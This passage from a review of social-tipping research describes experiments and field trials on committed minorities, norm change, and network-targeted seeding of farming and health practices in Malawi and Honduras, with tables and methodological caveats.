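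This experiment shows a change of equilibrium that sometimes lasted after the payment ended. But the experimenters paid everyone in the group, so the experiment cannot show whether paying a few would have been enough.

### How large a committed minority has to be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) varied the number of people who would not go along with the rest. They put 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The two earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name.

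The researchers then added confederates, who always typed a new name. Confederates made up less than 25% of five groups and between 25% and 31% of five others.

| Committed minority | Groups | Others using the new name at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% (largest 21%) | 5 | 6% on average |
| 25% to 27% | 4 | 72% to 100% |
| 31% | 1 | 100% |

The difference between the two sets of five groups is statistically significant ($p = 0.01$), and in one pair of groups, one extra confederate turned failure into success. This is the closest any of these trials comes to showing the jump that theory predicts when a budget passes its critical size.

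The critical size is lower than the simple theory implies. If everybody observes everybody and follows the majority, the coordinator needs half the group. But these participants saw only their own partners' choices, and Centola and colleagues could predict 80% of the names people typed by assuming that each person chooses based on roughly their last 12 encounters. When confederates make up 25% of the group, a participant will occasionally meet mostly confederates. The chance that at least seven of 12 random partners are confederates is then about 1.4%, compared with 0.4% when confederates make up 20%. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch.

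Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal figure. In their model, the critical share is larger when people have longer memories, and slightly larger when they are biased towards the old convention. Neither name in the experiment was better, so it shows a group changing equilibrium but not escaping from a bad one.

The confederates correspond to anchors because they never gave in, but they worked for the researchers, so the experiment does not show what recruiting such people would cost. They also stayed until the end. They could presumably have left without effect once everyone else had adopted the new name, but the researchers did not test this. The choice of seeds could not matter, because Centola and colleagues linked everyone in a group to everyone else.

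### Groups that keep an outdated norm

A group can also stay with a norm that most members no longer like. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied this with 1,020 students in 54 groups, nearly all with 20 people. In each period, everyone met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue, and all the groups settled on it. Over time, payoffs shifted for one person after another until everyone could earn more from green. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which rose with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so the first people to leave blue paid the most.

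Andreoni and colleagues summarise the incentives in a tipping threshold. It is the share of people who must already have left blue before leaving pays even for someone who doesn't expect to influence anybody:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{b}{p}\Big),$$

where $b$ is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and $p$ is the largest possible penalty. If the gain is 40% of the penalty, the threshold is 30%. They predicted that groups would change when the threshold was below about 35% and stay stuck when it was above.

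| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| One poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
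| Reward for four people | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. The model also gives the right outcome for all ten of Centola and colleagues' groups.

Changing everybody's payoffs worked in 11 of 12 groups. A poll, which left payoffs unchanged, worked nearly as well as changing the threshold. As in Brandts and Cooper's experiment, what people expected of one another seems to have mattered as much as the money. When participants could set the penalties, they made themselves worse off by setting them so high that five of six groups stayed on blue.

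The condition closest to paying a few players was the reward for four people, which went to those who had chosen the winning colour for the longest time. A cluster of early leavers formed in all six groups, but only three groups changed. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the prize motivated the people most willing to go first but not those who were slightly less willing, who were also needed for the change. Four people are 20% of a group, well short of the 43% at which everyone has a reason to follow.

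The evidence on whether the reward worked is weak. If three of the 12 groups in the baseline and reward conditions had been going to change regardless, all three would have been in the reward condition about 9% of the time. The reward also differs from a subsidy to chosen anchors, because nobody knew in advance who would receive it, and if blue survived, it went to people who had stayed with blue. It paid people for choosing the option that won, which early on could mean either leaving blue or staying with it.

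Most of the people who started a change would have earned more if everybody had chosen blue throughout. They were more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform than other participants. A coordinator who could identify such people might not need to cover the full shortfall in their payoffs.

### Two seed farmers per village in Malawi

None of these laboratory experiments had a network in which some positions were better than others. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, tested ways of choosing which farmers to train as seeds in 200 villages in Malawi. Government farming advisers trained two farmers in each village in pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Almost nobody in these villages had used it before, and it raised yields by an estimated 44% for trained farmers who adopted it.

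The researchers mapped who talks to whom about farming, and assigned 50 villages at random to each of four ways of choosing the two farmers:

- **Advisers' choice.** The advisers picked two farmers as they normally would.
- **Two-contact model.** The researchers simulated a spread in which most farmers need two informed contacts, and chose the best pair. Both farmers were usually central, and 18% of households knew both.
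- **One-contact model.** They did the same for a spread in which one informed contact is enough. This usually gave one central farmer and one on the edge of the network, and 6% of households knew both.
- **Location.** They used the two-contact model again, but treated households that live near each other as linked. The pair were close together but not central, and 10% of households knew both.

The table gives results for farmers other than the seeds. The first column of figures gives percentages, and the others give differences from it in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The year 3 figures cover 141 villages.

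| | Advisers' choice | Location | One-contact model | Two-contact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages with any adopter, year 2 | 42 | +11 (10) | +16 (10) | +25 (9) |
| Villages with any adopter, year 3 | 54 | +19 (11) | +19 (11) | +30 (10) |
| Farmers adopting, year 2 | 3.8 | +3.8 (2.7) | +3.6 (1.7) | +3.6 (1.6) |
| Farmers adopting, year 3 | 7.5 | +1.3 (3.4) | +0.6 (2.2) | +3.6 (2.6) |

Seeding two central farmers made it much more likely that someone else in the village would adopt. By year 3 this had happened in about 85% of those villages, compared with 54% of villages where the advisers chose the farmers. The increase in the share of farmers adopting is less certain, and by year 3 it could be due to chance.

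The trial is weaker evidence for the two-contact model, because the differences between the two-contact and one-contact villages could be due to chance in all four rows. The two-contact seeds did significantly better only in year 3, in villages where pit planting was least familiar, and that is one of several subgroup comparisons. It is also unclear whether centrality explains the results, because the pairs chosen by location were less central than the advisers' picks, but the estimates for the villages with those pairs are higher.

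Two other findings support the idea that farmers need more than one contact. In year 1, farmers who knew both seeds were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than those who knew neither, while knowing one seed made almost no difference. In year 2, knowing both raised adoption by 3.9 points and knowing one raised it by 1.2, but this gap could be chance ($p = 0.16$). The simulations also fit the data better if farmers need two contacts. If one had been enough, about 85% of the villages where advisers chose the seeds should have had another adopter by year 2, twice the share that did. Beaman and colleagues accept that the data can't rule out other reasons why central farmers do better.

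The seeds received a gift worth $8 if they used pit planting in the first year, and nothing for persuading others. About 30% used it that year, compared with 5% of similar farmers without training, and the share stayed roughly constant after the gift ended. The theory assumes that all seeds are active, but most never used pit planting. Villagers could still learn from them, because in this model a farmer needs informed contacts rather than contacts who have adopted.

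The trial tests how information spreads more than it tests a change of equilibrium, because a farmer's maize grows no better when the neighbours also dig pits. Farmers who know how to dig pits and find it profitable have no reason to stop if others stop. After three years, about 11% of farmers had adopted the technique in the best group of villages, and nothing in the data resembles a village tipping to high adoption.

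The trial also had no villages with random seeds, so it does not settle whether targeting beats random choice. Two well-placed farmers did better than two whom local experts chose. Targeting may not require a map of the network. In Beaman and colleagues' simulations, asking roughly seven people per village whom they talk to about farming gave 84% to 90% of the gains from targeting.

### Seeding more and fewer households in Honduras

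Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, varied the number of seeds and compared targeted seeds with random ones. Their trial enrolled 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages in Honduras. Depending on the village, community health workers visited 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100% of households monthly for 22 months to give advice on pregnancy, birth and infant care.

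In half the villages, the researchers chose households at random. In the other half, they picked a random household but visited one of its social contacts, also chosen at random. This favours well-connected people, because someone with many friends is more likely to be a contact of the household picked. The method doesn't require a map of the social network, although the researchers made one for the trial.

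The researchers surveyed people in all the households before the programme and about two years later, on 117 items of knowledge, attitude and practice. For each item, they estimated the smallest share of households they could visit and still get results statistically indistinguishable from visiting every household. For the belief that fathers should attend prenatal care, that share was 39% when they chose households at random and 32% when they chose nominated friends.

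| Items | Where nominating friends needed fewer visits | Average saving on those items (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All 117 | 34 | 7.4 points (5.1 to 9.7) |
| The 33 that changed in visited households | 12 | 12.3 points (6.7 to 18.0) |
| All 117, counting only households that got at least 15 visits | 93 | 2.9 points (2.2 to 3.6) |

These averages cover only the items on which nomination did better, so they overstate the typical gain. In a broader comparison of people whom nobody visited, the saving was 1.5 points across the 113 items for which both methods came close to the results of visiting everyone. The average village had 57 enrolled households, so 7.4 points is about four households and 1.5 points is less than one. A coordinator who chose households at random could therefore make up the difference with a few extra households, as Akbarpour and colleagues' theory predicts when one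 contact is enough.

The claim that visiting part of a village works as well as visiting all of it needs caution, because the programme had a clear effect on visited households for only 33 of the 117 items. If visiting everyone changes nothing, then visiting a third of households, or none, will give indistinguishable results. The share of people who believed that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child was 98.7% both in fully visited villages and in those where health workers visited about a third of households. Knowledge that babies should have only breast milk for six months had more room to improve, with 29.5% of people knowing this in unvisited villages and 50.7% in fully visited ones.

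Some influence reached people the programme never visited. Of the 44 items about practice, 11 showed a significant effect from visits to direct contacts and ten from visits to people further away. With no spread, about two of the 44 would be expected to pass a 5% test by chance.

The threshold Airoldi and Christakis report is the share of households beyond which further visits brought no detectable gain, and it differs from item to item. Ordinary diminishing returns can produce such a threshold without a second equilibrium. The households received advice rather than payment. The last survey came shortly after the visits ended, so the trial can't show whether the changes lasted.

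Knowledge spread more easily than practices, and visiting a larger share of households did more for practices than for knowledge, as one would expect if people need only one contact to learn something but several to act on it. Larson, Lewis and Rodríguez (2018), in *From Chatter to Action*, found a similar difference when they gave a few people in rural Uganda useful information. The news spread by simple word of mouth, but whether people acted on it depended on the network in a different way.

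*Algorithms for seeding social networks* (Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues, 2022) reports that choosing seeds by their network position also worked in urban India, where it substantially raised the adoption of a public health measure, partly among people who were not in the original treatment group.

### Predictions these trials did not test

In the laboratory experiments, groups moved between equilibria, but every participant had the same position in the group. The field trials took place in real networks, but probably without a second equilibrium. None of these studies therefore tested the central prediction that paying a few well-chosen players moves a whole network to a high-activity equilibrium and keeps it there after the payments end.

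The methods for choosing players have had little testing on people. Beaman and colleagues chose pairs of seeds by simulating the spread, but they assumed the farmers' thresholds rather than measuring them. None of the trials used a removal search or replaced anchors during play. None placed anchors to stop an active network from unravelling, although the groups that collapsed after Brandts and Cooper cut the bonus would have been well suited to such a test.

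The trials also provide little evidence about how much to pay. None of them tested paying each player the exact shortfall, ranking players so that no low equilibrium remains, or giving partial payments to many players instead of full payments to a few. Only Brandts and Cooper compared amounts, and they found that the size of the bonus hardly mattered. That doesn't contradict the theory of shortfalls, because none of their bonuses was large enough to make it worthwhile for a player to raise effort alone.

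A small change to their game would test several of these predictions at once. At a bonus rate of 6, experimenters could pay three of the four employees a little over 200 each for choosing an effort of 40. That covers what each would lose if the others did nothing, so all three should choose 40. The fourth would then earn 240 by choosing 40 and 200 by staying at zero, and so should join them without a subsidy. Paying only two employees should fail, because each of the other two would gain from choosing 40 only if the other did too.

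If the same total of about 600 were split equally among all four players, a lone volunteer would still be 50 worse off, so the equilibrium at zero would survive. If players simply follow their best responses, paying three in full should therefore work better than paying four in part. The groups in Barcelona and Cleveland give some reason to doubt this, since most of them moved above zero after a bonus that did not cover anyone's risk.
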